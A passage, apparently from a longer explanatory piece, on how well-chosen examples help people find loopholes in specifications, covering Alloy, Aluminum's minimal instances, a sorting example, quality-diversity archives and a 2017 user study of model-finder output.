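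These methods select what a person sees and rely on that person to recognize a loophole. In the hockey experiment, developers matched six of RAID's strategies to exploits they already knew, which is easier than recognizing a new one.

### Examples for authors of logical specifications

People who write specifications in formal logic face the same problem on a smaller scale. Alloy, a modeling language developed by Daniel Jackson's group at MIT, has a model finder that searches for examples satisfying a specification, up to a size the user sets. It shows one example, called an instance, and the user can ask for the next. The order is largely arbitrary, so a revealing instance may come first or after hundreds of dull ones.

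In 2013, Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues introduced Aluminum, a modified version of Alloy that shows only minimal instances, which would violate the specification if anything were removed from them. The user can then add a fact and see the minimal instances that include it.

Suppose an author specifies sorting by requiring only that the output be in order. The smallest instance has an empty input and an empty output, which is correct, so it doesn't expose the mistake. If the author also requires the input to contain a number, the smallest instance has one number in the input and none in the output. This makes it hard to miss that the specification doesn't require the output to contain the input's numbers.

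The same specification also accepts outputs containing numbers that were not in the input. Minimal instances do not reveal this opposite mistake, because they contain no extra numbers unless the author adds them. Quality-diversity search has an advantage here, because an archive sorted by output length would keep both examples that are too short and ones that are too long.

It is less clear that well-chosen examples help people. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* (2017), Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested several kinds of model-finder output on advanced students, including minimal instances and maximal ones, to which nothing more can be added. Most kinds did not help the students, and some misled them.

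A principled way to order examples can therefore still fail to help the people who use it. An archive's owner could test a review method by planting a known loophole in the archive and counting how many reviewers notice it. If half do, three independent reviewers would all miss it about one time in eight.
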